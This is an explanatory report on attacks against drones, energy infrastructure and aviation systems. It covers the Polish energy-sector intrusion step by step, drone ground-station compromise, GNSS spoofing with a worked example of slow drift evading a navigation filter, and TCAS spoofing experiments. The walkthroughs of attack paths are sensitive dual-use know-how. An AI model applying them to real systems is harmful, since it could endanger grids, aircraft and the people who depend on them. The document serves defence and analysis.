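When a drone returns, its operators connect it to a computer to collect video and flight logs. An attack can then spread from the drone to the ground station. A memory card may carry malware, or a compromised drone may present itself to the computer as a keyboard and type commands. An attacker can also design a log file to exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh recommend treating every returning vehicle as an untrusted device and opening its files on a separate, well-protected machine.

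An adversary who captures a drone has plenty of time to extract its keys, passwords and radio settings, which may help them impersonate or jam the rest of the fleet. The owner should replace any shared keys after losing a drone, even a cheap one. If the drone later turns up, the owner has to consider that someone may have added hardware or changed the firmware.

### Where the evidence is thin

Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh counted how many paper titles clearly dealt with each combination of physical medium and phase:

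| Medium | Before | During | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cable or tether | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Radio | 331 | 576 | 1 |
| Light | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Sound | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Satellite | 58 | 178 | 0 |

Radio and satellite account for 95 per cent of the entries, and only one entry concerns the period after deployment. Titles are a crude measure, because a study of data recovered from crashed drones may not name a link in its title. The table also groups studies by medium, so it doesn't show how many cover links between vehicles rather than links to a control station.

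Wording alone can't explain some of the gaps. Radio signals fade quickly in water, so underwater vehicles usually use sound to communicate over long distances, yet only 10 entries concern sound. Field tests are scarce everywhere. A separate tally of test settings, which covers only a small part of the collection, has 38 entries for simulations, 23 for laboratory experiments and 10 for field tests.

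Maintenance connections appear less often than their importance would suggest. Cable is one of the main ways to load firmware and missions, but it accounts for only 15 of the 417 entries before deployment. Attackers have no reason to prefer the routes that researchers have studied most.

### The interface between crewed and uncrewed aircraft

The map has no separate category for links between an uncrewed vehicle and a crewed partner. *Threat Analysis and Assessment Based on a Collaboration Interface for Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (Kim and Kim, 2026) focuses on these links. It defines a collaboration interface as a point where crewed and uncrewed systems exchange data or commands, and distinguishes two types. The air-to-air interface connects the crewed aircraft directly to the drone, and the air-to-ground interface connects either aircraft to the ground station.

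Kim and Kim tested one scenario for each type in a drone simulator that uses ArduPilot and MAVLink and has deliberate security flaws. In the first, an attacker intercepts the drone's position reports and sends false ones to the crewed aircraft. They call this GPS spoofing, but the drone still receives correct satellite signals and flies its planned route, and only the pilot's display is wrong. In the second, the attacker changes the reported battery level to zero, so the operator orders a healthy drone to return.

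To score a scenario, they first divide it into attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue based on real cyberattacks. They then compare the techniques in pairs and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 to 9. If they judge technique A twice as important as B, and B three times as important as C, they must also judge A six times as important as C to be fully consistent. The weights for A, B and C are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

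Each technique *i* also gets a likelihood score *L* and an impact score *I* from 1 to 5. With *w* as the weight, the scores for the whole scenario are

$$L_{\text{total}} = \sum_i w_i L_i, \qquad I_{\text{total}} = \sum_i w_i I_i$$

Kim and Kim calculated these scores twice. The narrow version includes only techniques that an attacker carries out at the interface, while the wide version adds those that reflect effects on the rest of the mission. A five-by-five grid turns each pair of scores into a risk level:

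| Scenario | Scope | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| False position | Narrow | 3.60 | 2.96 | Low |
| False position | Wide | 3.67 | 3.82 | Medium |
| False battery level | Narrow | 4.53 | 2.77 | Low |
| False battery level | Wide | 3.41 | 3.11 | Medium |

The paper gives the last impact score as 3.04 elsewhere, but this does not change the risk level. Kim and Kim conclude that assessing only the interface underestimates the threat to the mission. That is sensible, since a false battery reading does little harm until someone acts on it. But the wider assessment adds techniques chosen for their effects on the mission, so its impact score was almost certain to be higher.

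The likelihood scores are harder to interpret. When the scope widens, the battery scenario's likelihood falls by more than a point because the added techniques change the weights and the average, even though the attack is the same and no harder. Kim and Kim say that likelihood in their method is not the probability of an attack.

A weighted average can also hide an obstacle. Suppose A and B in the earlier example each have a likelihood of 4, while C has a likelihood of 1 because it is barely practical. The weighted average is 3.7, but if the attack cannot succeed without C, the whole attack is barely practical too.

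Kim and Kim check their comparisons for consistency, and all of them pass. The judgements therefore agree with one another, but they could still all be wrong in the same direction. Kim and Kim made the judgements themselves, without outside experts, and did not test how much different weights would change the results.

They also scored the scenarios with two established methods, one from NIST and one from the road-vehicle industry. Under both, the false battery reading has an impact score half a point higher than the false position. Kim and Kim's method reverses the order. The choice of method would therefore change which report an organisation protects first, and a simulator cannot show which attack the organisation is more likely to face.

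## How does a break-in at an unstaffed site reach a staffed one?

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers tried to wreck equipment across Poland's energy sector. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company, seemingly chosen opportunistically. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which the national computer emergency team published in January 2026, compares the attacks to arson because the attackers wanted only to destroy and asked for no ransom.

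A turbine also stopped that morning at a second, smaller plant, and investigators needed more than three months to work out why. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the shutdown to attackers who moved from a wind farm's unstaffed substation into the plant through a private mobile network. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that entered industrial systems through such a network.

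### The wind and solar farms

A wind or solar farm joins the grid at a substation, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts. Usually nobody works there. The distribution operator, the company that runs the regional grid, monitors and controls the connection through a remote terminal unit. This small computer reports readings and carries out commands. Maintenance staff log in remotely.

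At every affected substation, a single FortiGate device served as both the firewall and the gateway for remote logins. Its login service was exposed to the internet and required only a username and password. The attackers later reset these devices to factory settings, which destroyed many of the logs, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the attackers got in. Some of the devices had known flaws for long periods, including ones that let an outsider run code on them. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across many sites, so one stolen password could have given attackers access to several farms.

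Many of the substations had divided their networks into segments, but the FortiGate controlled the traffic between those segments, and the attackers had administrator rights on it. They probably used those rights to obtain the password of an account that could reach every segment. If no such account had existed, they could have changed the settings to give themselves the same access.

Default passwords then opened most of the equipment behind the gateway:

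| Equipment | Purpose | Way in | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi remote terminal units, at most farms | Report to the grid operator and carry out its commands | Default account | Corrupted firmware made them restart endlessly |
| Mikronika remote terminal units | Same | Default login with full rights | Attackers deleted all the files |
| Hitachi protection relays, in two cases | Detect and isolate electrical faults | Default file-transfer account | Relays shut down and could not restart |
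| Display computers, at some farms | Show the state of the substation | Default administrator password | A wiper, a program that destroys data, ran on them |
| Moxa serial device servers, at every farm | Connect older serial equipment to the network | Default login | Attackers reset them, changed the password and set an unreachable address |

Where a display computer had a different administrator password, the attackers tried to break it, failed, and left the machine undamaged.

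Signed firmware might not have helped. Some of the Hitachi units could check the digital signature on an update, but nobody had switched the check on. Even if it had been on, the attackers could have bypassed it through a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a later version.

The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The wrecked terminal units only relayed commands and readings, so the farms kept generating electricity, as Enercon's turbines had during the Viasat outage. The attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well. According to CERT Polska, the Polish grid would have remained stable at the time even if all 30 farms had stopped.

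That finding depends on the number of farms. Dragos, a security company that worked on the response, warns in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* that similar access to more sites at once could disrupt the power supply. It says small energy sites are hard to protect because they are numerous, have tight budgets and are often too small for regulations to apply. It adds that they tend to share a standard configuration, so an attack that works at one can work at the next. Dragos sells protection for such sites, but the Polish evidence supports its point about shared configurations. The same kinds of default login worked at farm after farm, and the attackers had automated at least part of the destruction, working through each site's devices in order of network address.

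### From the wind farm to the power plant

The smaller plant produces heat and electricity together and supplies heat to about 50,000 people. At about 7 a.m., the attack stopped the plant's steam turbine and the system that treats its process water.

Investigators traced the attack to a device inside the plant, a WAGO industrial controller with a built-in mobile modem. They first suspected that someone had accidentally exposed it to the internet, but a check of Polish internet addresses ruled that out. They then learned the controller communicated with the distribution operator over a private APN (access point name), a closed section of a mobile phone network that only devices with the right SIM cards can join. From there they traced the attack back to the wind farm.

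In chronological order, the attackers took these steps:

1. They entered the wind farm's network through its internet-facing gateway.
2. From that network they logged in to a Teltonika cellular router, which connected the substation to the private mobile network.
3. They sent their own traffic through the router into the private network, and from 18 December scanned it for other devices.
4. They found the plant's WAGO controller and logged in as its administrator with the default password.
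5. They used the controller to enter the plant's industrial network, explored it for a week, and shut down the turbine on 29 December.

To guard against attacks from substations, the distribution operator required all communication between its network and a remote terminal unit to pass over a serial link using DNP3, a protocol for grid data. Such a link carries readings and commands but gives an intruder no general network connection. CERT Polska considers this a useful barrier between a compromised substation and the operator's network. The wind farm followed the rule, with a serial cable running from the terminal unit to the router.

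But the router also had an Ethernet connection to the substation's ordinary network, where it offered an administrative web page and a remote command service. The requirements for grid data did not cover this administrative interface, and nobody had set separate requirements for it. The attackers already controlled the firewall that managed this part of the network, so they could reach the router without using the serial cable. Once logged in, they could use the router's mobile connection.

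The company that installed the router had changed its default password. CERT Polska could not determine whether the attackers had obtained the new password or exploited a flaw in the router.

The next step was possible because the private network was misconfigured to let any device on it contact any other. Each site had joined to communicate with the distribution operator, which required only a link between the two. In a hypothetical network of 100 sites, the operator would need 100 links, and the misconfiguration would open another 4,950 between the sites. CERT Polska surveyed organisations that use private mobile networks and found that this configuration was common in Poland. It believes the same is true in other countries.

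At the plant's end, every device on the private network could open the WAGO controller's administrative page, and the "admin" account still had its default password. The controller's remote command service was off by default on the mobile side, but an administrator could switch it on from that page, and the attackers appear to have done so, judging by the mobile company's logs. The controller could also reach the plant's supervisory control system and the network segments that held the controllers for key processes. An attack graph limited to the plant's own internet connections would not have shown this route.

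The attackers tried twice, three days apart, to log in to the plant's firewall and failed both times. They also tried two computers that ran remote desktop services, apparently without success. But on Christmas Day they connected to three Siemens controllers, probably to prepare for the attack. Much of this exploration, including a network scan on the Sunday before Christmas, took place when few people were likely to be watching.

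The attackers returned at about 5:30 a.m. on 29 December. They switched the Siemens controllers to stop mode and set a password that prevented staff from restarting or reprogramming them. They also reset ten network devices and gave them unreachable addresses, as they had at the wind farms.

### The response at the plant

Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, so the staff first assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. They reported the shutdown to the authorities for information only. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other incidents that day. Without those incidents, the report might have been filed as a contractor's error, so CERT Polska asks companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

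The operators began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers remained active in the network until about 10:10. During that time, they could have tried to stop equipment that the staff had just restored. Before leaving, they opened the supervisory control system's web page, probably to see how much damage they had done.

The operators reset the Siemens controllers to factory settings to get past the attackers' password, then loaded backups of their programs. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. But the resets erased the controllers' logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them.

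The attackers destroyed more of the evidence themselves. They damaged the WAGO controller's storage so that the controller could no longer start, and investigators recovered nothing useful from its memory in a laboratory. About half an hour after their last activity in the plant, they reset the wind farm's router, and finally its FortiGate. The router happened to run an older version of its software that kept a record of events even after a factory reset. CERT Polska used that record and the mobile company's logs to reconstruct the route.

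The quick recovery therefore meant losing the Siemens logs. The operators had good reason to put the repair first, because 50,000 people depended on the plant for heat in freezing weather. If the controllers had been sending copies of their logs to another machine, the operators could have made the repair just as quickly without losing the logs.

The attackers closed their own route when they wrecked the WAGO controller. The repair did not close it, because nobody at the plant knew about the private network yet.

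### The larger plant

At the larger plant, the attackers targeted ordinary Windows computers and servers. Someone had been inside its network between March and July 2025, looking at industrial control systems and stealing the database of user accounts. CERT Polska thought the pattern of activity suggested that the same group carried out the attack late that year, but could not fully confirm it. The late-2025 attackers entered through a FortiGate device, using accounts without two-factor authentication.

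On 29 December the attackers put a wiper, which researchers named DynoWiper, in a shared folder and used the network's own administrative tools to make other computers run it. Antivirus software did not recognise the file. The plant also had endpoint detection and response software, which monitors how programs behave. It had planted decoy files on the computers and raised an alarm when a program began to alter them. It stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The attackers modified the wiper and tried again the same day, but failed again. ESET, which makes the detection software, says the software appears to have interfered with all three versions of the wiper that the attackers used.

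Even there, the protection had gaps. The attackers started one server from a separate copy of Linux and overwrote parts of its disks, which the endpoint software could not detect because it ran only under Windows. Months earlier, the software had detected a probable attempt to steal passwords, but the intruder at that time still went on to copy the whole account database.

This defence would probably have done little to protect the smaller plant. Industrial controllers rarely have room for endpoint software, and the attackers there stopped the turbine by sending the Siemens controllers commands that an engineer might send during maintenance, so they didn't need a wiper.

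### What would have stopped the attack

CERT Polska makes eight recommendations to organisations that use private mobile networks. It does not match each one to a step of the attack, but its account of the attack makes most of the matches clear:

| Recommendation | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|
| Audit the private network and stop its devices from contacting one another | Blocks the step from the wind farm's router to the plant's controller |
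| Treat the private network as untrusted, like the internet if the organisation cannot check its security | Puts a barrier between the WAGO controller and the rest of the plant |
| Allow only necessary, listed connections between the gateway device and the industrial network | Blocks the step from the WAGO controller to the Siemens controllers |
| Monitor traffic between the two networks for anything unusual | Could have revealed the scanning eight days before the shutdown |
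| Collect the gateway devices' logs in a central place | Could have revealed the administrator's login, and keeps the evidence if someone wrecks the device |
| Close administrative services on the private network's side | Leaves no WAGO login page for the attackers to find |
| Change default passwords | Blocks the login to the WAGO controller, unless the attackers have another way in |
| Include private networks in security tests | Could have exposed the open links beforehand |

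Stopping the devices from contacting one another seems to give the most protection for the effort, because whoever manages the private network can protect every site with one change, while the other measures require each site to do its own work. Some organisations need their devices to communicate directly, and CERT Polska advises them to assess what would happen if an attacker took over one.

A filter between the WAGO controller and the plant would have to run on a separate device, because the attackers had administrator rights on the controller and could have changed any rule stored there.

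The recommendations do little about the first two steps. A second login step at the wind farm's gateway would have stopped an attacker who had only a stolen password, but it might not have stopped one who exploited a flaw in the FortiGate. The advice on administrative services covers the side of a device that faces the private network, but the attackers reached the wind farm's router from the other side. A security test that included the router might have found this weakness. The simplest remedy would have been for the distribution operator to apply its requirements to the whole router instead of just the serial link.

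### Who was responsible

Investigators disagree about which group carried out the attacks. CERT Polska found a large overlap between the hijacked servers and routers that the attackers used and those of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and other companies call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. The group had shown interest in energy companies before, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack.

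ESET studied the wiper instead and found similarities to a program that Sandworm had used in Ukraine. Sandworm is a group usually attributed to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The attackers also distributed the wiper in a way that Sandworm often uses. ESET attributes the wiper to Sandworm with medium confidence. Dragos attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska also saw similarities between the wiper and Sandworm's tools, but considered them too general to show whether Sandworm took part.

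Both groups may have been involved. ESET did not see how the attackers first got in and says another group may have gained access for them, as one did for Sandworm in Ukraine in 2025. In July 2026 Britain and the European Union blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). The FBI has linked the Berserk Bear group to the same unit, so the governments' conclusion fits CERT Polska's better than ESET's.

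### From a drone to its control station

In a drone fleet, as in the Polish network, many unstaffed machines communicate with one staffed site. Most research on drone security is about how an attacker could take over the drone. Aleks (2026), in the talk *Infected Drones*, started with a drone that an attacker already controls and showed how to use it against the ground control station.

Nick Aleks, who founded the security company ASEC, argues that the station is a more valuable target than a drone. It has the operator, the mission data, a full operating system and access to the other drones. It also becomes more valuable as fleets grow, because a few operators may now supervise dozens or hundreds of drones.

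Aleks audited six programs and software libraries that communicate with drones over MAVLink, including the popular ground station programs QGroundControl and Mission Planner. All six had the same flaw in their trust boundary, the point where a program should stop assuming that incoming data are safe and start checking them. He reports 14 findings from this flaw, including two complete ways for an attacker to run code on the operator's computer.

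These findings come from a researcher's audit and don't show whether criminals or armed forces have used such a route. The starting point is realistic, though, given the missing authentication in PX4.

In the search team, an attacker who infected one drone could go through the station to reach the other three drones and perhaps the crewed aircraft. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, a short summary of the talk, that an infected drone can also attack the rest of the fleet directly, because the drones already communicate and partly trust one another.

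Message signing would make it harder to infect the first drone by radio, but it would not protect the station afterwards, because an infected drone already has a valid key. In the programme of Open Source Summit Europe (2026), Yogesh Sardana of the telecommunications company Airtel writes that almost no PX4 fleet uses signing. He blames a lack of ready-made tools for distributing, replacing and cancelling keys across dozens of drones in flight.

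Some of CERT Polska's advice would work for drones too. An owner can block connections between drones that don't need to cooperate, and can keep the ground station's computer off the office network. The wind farm had no need to contact the power plant, so the distribution operator could have closed that route without losing anything. But a ground station has to receive messages from its drones, so its software has to check each one for harmful content, even when it comes from the right drone and carries a valid signature.

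## What happens when an attacker feeds the system false data?

An attacker who deceives a drone's sensors can make it send its ground station a correctly signed but false message, even if the drone has no malware on it. The attacker needs no password or software flaw. The drone's computer works as designed, but with false measurements. Attackers can also deceive machine vision and language models, but one transmitter sending false satellite navigation signals can mislead many drones, ships and airliners at once.

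### How spoofing works

An attacker who can forge navigation satellite signals can falsify a receiver's time as well as its position, because the receiver calculates both from those signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A clock error of one microsecond would change that distance by 300 metres, so the receiver treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, along with its three coordinates, and needs signals from four satellites to solve for them.

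Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) explains that their signals are weak by the time they reach the receiver. Jamming leaves the receiver without a position, so the navigation system can switch to another method. Spoofing uses stronger counterfeit signals to produce a position that looks normal but is wrong.

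Civil GPS has no authentication, as Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* points out. Engineers have developed ways to authenticate satellite signals, but according to *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025), the vast majority of receivers don't support them. An attacker can also record genuine signals and replay them, and the delay alone changes the position the receiver calculates.

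### Why a slow drift passes the check

Many vehicles combine satellite readings with motion sensors in a program called a navigation filter. The filter predicts where the vehicle should be now from its last position and its measured motion, then compares the prediction with the next satellite reading. If the difference is too large, it rejects the reading. Otherwise it moves its estimate towards the reading:

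$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K \times (\text{reading} - \text{prediction})$$

*K* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the reading gets.

Suppose a drone's filter updates once a second and rejects any reading more than 5 metres from its prediction. A spoofer who moved the false position by 300 metres at once would fail the check. One who moves it by 0.5 metres every second also reaches 300 metres, in ten minutes, and every reading may pass. If *K* is 1, the filter adopts each reading completely, so the next one differs from the prediction by only 0.5 metres. With a smaller *K*, the estimate lags behind the false position, and the difference grows towards 0.5/*K*. Ignoring ordinary measurement errors, the results are:

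| *K* | Difference grows towards | Result |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | Every reading passes; estimate is 300 m wrong after ten minutes |
| 0.2 | 2.5 m | Every reading passes; estimate is 298 m wrong after ten minutes |
| 0.05 | 10 m | Filter rejects the reading after 14 seconds, when its estimate is about 2 m wrong |

A small *K*, which the last row seems to favour, can cause false alarms because motion sensors drift too. An airliner's inertial system, which calculates position from acceleration and rotation, typically drifts by roughly a nautical mile an hour, which is also about 0.5 metres per second. This normal drift would produce the same differences and trigger the same alarm. The check can show that the satellite readings and the motion sensors disagree, but not which of them is wrong. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks* cites recent work on spoofing that varies slowly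 to escape detection by receivers that combine the two.

The drone can detect the drift only with a sensor that measures its position against something the spoofer doesn't control. A camera can match the ground below to a stored map, and radio beacons or a controller's radar can provide an independent position. A barometer and a compass can't detect a sideways drift. Measuring the distance to the ground station by radio helps only when the drone drifts in certain directions. If the drone is 5 kilometres away, moving 300 metres at right angles to the line between it and the station changes that distance by just 9 metres.

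The search team's drones could also compare positions with one another, but a spoofer may shift all four positions by the same amount, so the formation still looks intact. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) uses parallax to address this problem. The distance and direction to a nearby transmitter differ noticeably from drone to drone, while a satellite's direction is almost the same for all of them.

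Signal strength can also help reveal GPS spoofing. Real signals come from many directions, so their strengths should not all change in the same way when the antenna turns. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) treats an unnatural symmetry in the signal strengths as a sign of spoofing. Its method uses measurements that standard receivers already make, so it needs no special antenna.

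### The White Sands tests

When the autopilot tries to correct for a false position, it moves the drone off its route. If the reported position drifts east, the autopilot steers west to stay on the planned route. After ten minutes in the example above, the drone would be about 300 metres west of the route while the operator's map showed it on course.

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin used a hand-built spoofer to send false signals to an $80,000 university-owned drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, the signals made the drone's receiver calculate that it was rising straight up. The drone then dropped sharply. *Drone Hack* says the spoofer was half a mile away, while the laboratory's account in Scientific American says about half a kilometre.

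*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) then worked out the conditions a spoofer must meet to capture a drone, and analysed how to control it afterwards. Its model of the drone was simple. Leading a real drone to a chosen place is harder than forcing it down, because the spoofer has to keep track of the drone's true position and how its autopilot responds. The demonstration also spoofed a civil receiver at short range, on a drone whose owner was cooperating.

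Six months before the test, Iran had captured an American CIA drone and claimed to have used spoofing. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models* repeats the claim as fact, citing an online list of spoofing events. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* is more careful, describing the fear of such attacks as "underscored — but not proven" by the Iranian case. The White Sands test made Iran's claim more plausible, but it doesn't prove the claim because the test spoofed a civil receiver and military GPS is encrypted.

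### Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace

On 7 May 2026 two drones flew from Russian airspace into Latvia and hit a fuel depot in Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody, but Latvia's defence minister resigned three days later. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed the drones were Ukrainian and said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia.

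There were many other incidents. In late March, people found three stray drones in Finland, and about ten may have entered Estonian airspace, according to *Russia is deliberately directing Ukrainian drones into Baltic states* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026). On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down another drone over Estonia (Livingstone, 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*). *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026) says its total is probably an undercount and that some of the drones were Russian. The incursions continued into the autumn, and *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports at least four drones on one night in November.

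There is good evidence of spoofing from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Researchers led by Jarosław Cydejko of Gdynia Maritime University set up monitoring stations around the Gulf of Gdańsk and traced interference to two coastal sites in Kaliningrad, accurate to within a kilometre, according to The Insider. Both sites are near known Russian electronic warfare units. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) found frequent signs of spoofing in the positions that ships broadcast in the Baltic between December 2025 and February 2026. Some ships sailing east past the Danish island of Bornholm suddenly reported positions near Kaliningrad.

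In Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026), Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said Kaliningrad had 36 GPS spoofing antennas, up from three in early 2025. He put their range at 450 kilometres but did not explain how it was measured. Russia has repeatedly denied interfering with navigation.

This interference plausibly threw Ukrainian drones off course, especially as Livingstone reports that it spikes whenever they fly towards Russian targets. A stronger claim is that Russia deliberately steers them into NATO countries. Ukraine says it has intelligence to support this, but it also has an interest in blaming Russia for damage its own drones caused. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news outlet, points out that The Telegraph's investigation of such diversions did not provide full technical evidence. Satellite and motion data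 from a recovered drone would be more convincing.

The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung attributes the stray drones mainly to Russian defensive measures. It argues that Russia has too few conventional air defences for the scale of the Ukrainian attacks and so relies heavily on jamming and spoofing. It also notes that only a few of the hundreds of drones Ukraine launched towards north-western Russia strayed into neighbouring countries. Those drones may therefore have strayed as a side effect of Russia's defence, without anyone steering them there. Sybiha's statement about the depot fits either explanation, because Russia could deliberately divert a drone from its target without choosing where it ends up.

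### One false signal in a cockpit

Interference also affects crewed aircraft. Estonia said that 85 per cent of its civil flights had experienced signal interference, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, which cites a March 2026 report by the Polish Institute of International Affairs. Lithuania recorded a 22-fold increase in spoofing incidents over a year. The Estonian figure doesn't separate jamming from spoofing or show how many flights were in danger.

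In many aircraft, one satellite receiver supplies several systems that look independent to the crew. Suppose a spoofer shifts an airliner's apparent position by 40 kilometres and changes the time as well:

| Cockpit system | What it takes from the receiver | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Flight management system | Position | The autopilot follows the route from the wrong place |
| Clock | Time | Messages and records carry the wrong time |
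| Terrain warning | Position, to compare with a stored map of the ground | A false order to pull up, or no early warning of a real hill |
| Position broadcast | Position | Other aircraft and controllers receive the wrong location |

False position data can cause a common-mode failure, in which a single fault affects several systems at once. A pilot who checked the route map against the terrain display might find that they agreed, because both used the same false position.

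The airliner's inertial system could reveal the error, but in some designs the satellite receiver continually corrects the inertial position, so a false satellite position that drifts slowly can corrupt both. *C/N0 Analysis* reports that spoofing has misled flight management systems in recent incidents, and that combining navigation aids in this way can make the navigation systems in some aircraft fail. Ground beacons and controllers' radar remain independent. The radio altimeter is also independent because it measures height above the ground directly, but it works only at low altitude.

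Reuters notes that most modern airliners and major airports have other navigation tools if GPS fails. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes how jamming disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio, Finland. The crew climbed away, approached from another direction and landed on time. Crews can usually recognise jamming sooner than spoofing because the GPS position disappears.

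### A false aircraft

Airliners also carry the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), a last defence against mid-air collisions that works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with their altitude. A transponder waits 128 microseconds before replying, so TCAS can calculate the distance *R* from the total time Δ*T* and the speed of light *c*:

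$$R = \frac{c}{2}\left(\Delta T - 128\ \mu\text{s}\right)$$

When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS warns the crew. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Pilots must obey at once, even if a controller has told them to do something else. Some modern airliners can carry out the instruction automatically.

TCAS messages have no authentication, but timing requirements protected the system for years. An attacker has to reply early to make a false aircraft appear closer than the transmitter, and one earlier researcher's radio took over a thousand times too long to reply. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues carried out the first working attack on a certified TCAS unit in *On a Collision Course* (2024).

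Researchers connected certified Garmin equipment to a simulator that supplied altitude and speed as if the unit were in flight, and kept the antennas in a shielded cage so that no signal could reach a real aircraft. They ran the attack on a fast workstation with a commercial radio, hardware they estimated would cost about $10,000. Their system could reliably reply within 100 microseconds, 28 microseconds sooner than the standard delay, which made the false aircraft appear up to 4.2 kilometres closer than the transmitter.

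In 200 laboratory runs with a false aircraft placed very close, the first warning took up to 10 seconds and the resolution advisory up to 20. About 80 per cent of the runs produced an advisory within about 16 seconds, the time an aircraft flying at 950 kilometres an hour takes to cover 4.2 kilometres. From these times, Longo and colleagues estimated that the attack would succeed against a real aircraft about 80 per cent of the time.

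That test didn't involve an actual flight, and its numbers don't describe a typical one. An airliner at cruising speed is usually about 10 kilometres up, so it doesn't come within 4.2 kilometres of a transmitter at sea level. An airliner coming in to land at 250 kilometres an hour does come that close, but it takes a minute to fly 4.2 kilometres, which gives the attacker more time.

The attack would also be harder in real conditions. No other radio traffic interfered in the cage, but an attacker near an airport would have to pick out one aircraft's queries among many. The attacker would also need a powerful transmitter and have to know the aircraft's position precisely. A fixed transmitter can't change the direction from which the false aircraft seems to come, but this matters little because TCAS orders only vertical manoeuvres.

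In a simpler attack, they forged the command that ground stations use to reduce TCAS's sensitivity. TCAS doesn't check who sent it. The forged command turned off resolution advisories but left traffic warnings on, and it worked immediately every time. The setting lasts 240 seconds unless the attacker repeats the command.

The manufacturers that replied accepted the findings but saw no need to act, because the weakness is in the TCAS standard rather than in any one product. The European aviation regulator, EASA, promised to consider the results in future decisions. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote in its January 2025 advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, that owners can stop the forged ground command by upgrading the transponder or moving to the newer ACAS X system. CISA offered no mitigation for false aircraft and considered attacks outside a laboratory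 unlikely.

### The alerts at Washington

On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after the advisory, aircraft approaching Washington National Airport received collision alerts for traffic that nobody could see. In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the events from radio recordings and public flight data. Over three hours, eight aircraft reported resolution advisories and two others received only warnings. Some crews received TCAS commands to descend when they were only about 1,200 feet up, and three aircraft broke off their landings.

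The false aircraft appeared at the same altitude almost every time, and controllers' radar didn't show it. Longo and colleagues drew a circle around each real aircraft, with the radius set to the distance its TCAS had reported to the false one. The circles had no common point, so the signals couldn't have come from a stationary object at the reported distances. The researchers thought the best explanation was a ground transmitter that altered the timing of its replies. In a shielded enclosure, they showed that such a transmitter could make a false aircraft appear 1.9 kilometres closer by imitating an older type of transponder.

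According to a letter from a congressional committee, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traced the interference to equipment the Secret Service was using against drones near the approach path, though *Unknown Target* presents the events as evidence of a cyberattack. The events therefore show that false TCAS alerts can occur outside a laboratory, but not that anyone intended them. They also weaken CISA's assurance, and Longo and colleagues report that CISA is updating its advisory.

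Authentication would be hard to add to TCAS because nearly every aircraft would need new equipment. Until they all had it, an attacker could imitate an older aircraft that lacked it. TCAS also has to accept some doubtful signals, because missing a real aircraft is worse than raising a false alarm.

A more practical defence is for each aircraft to check the vertical angle from which a reply arrives. TCAS orders a descent only if the false aircraft appears to be above the real one, but a signal from a transmitter on the ground comes from below. At Washington the false aircraft seemed to be several hundred feet above the airliners, so this check could have exposed it. Aircraft could also check whether the signal's frequency shifts as much as it should for the apparent closing speed. Airlines could add either check to one aircraft at a time, without waiting for others to upgrade.

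## Does a human operator make the system safer from attack?

A person who supervises an automated system can notice things the system has no sensors to detect, and may be able to take over by hand. But an attacker can deceive, overload or lock out that person.

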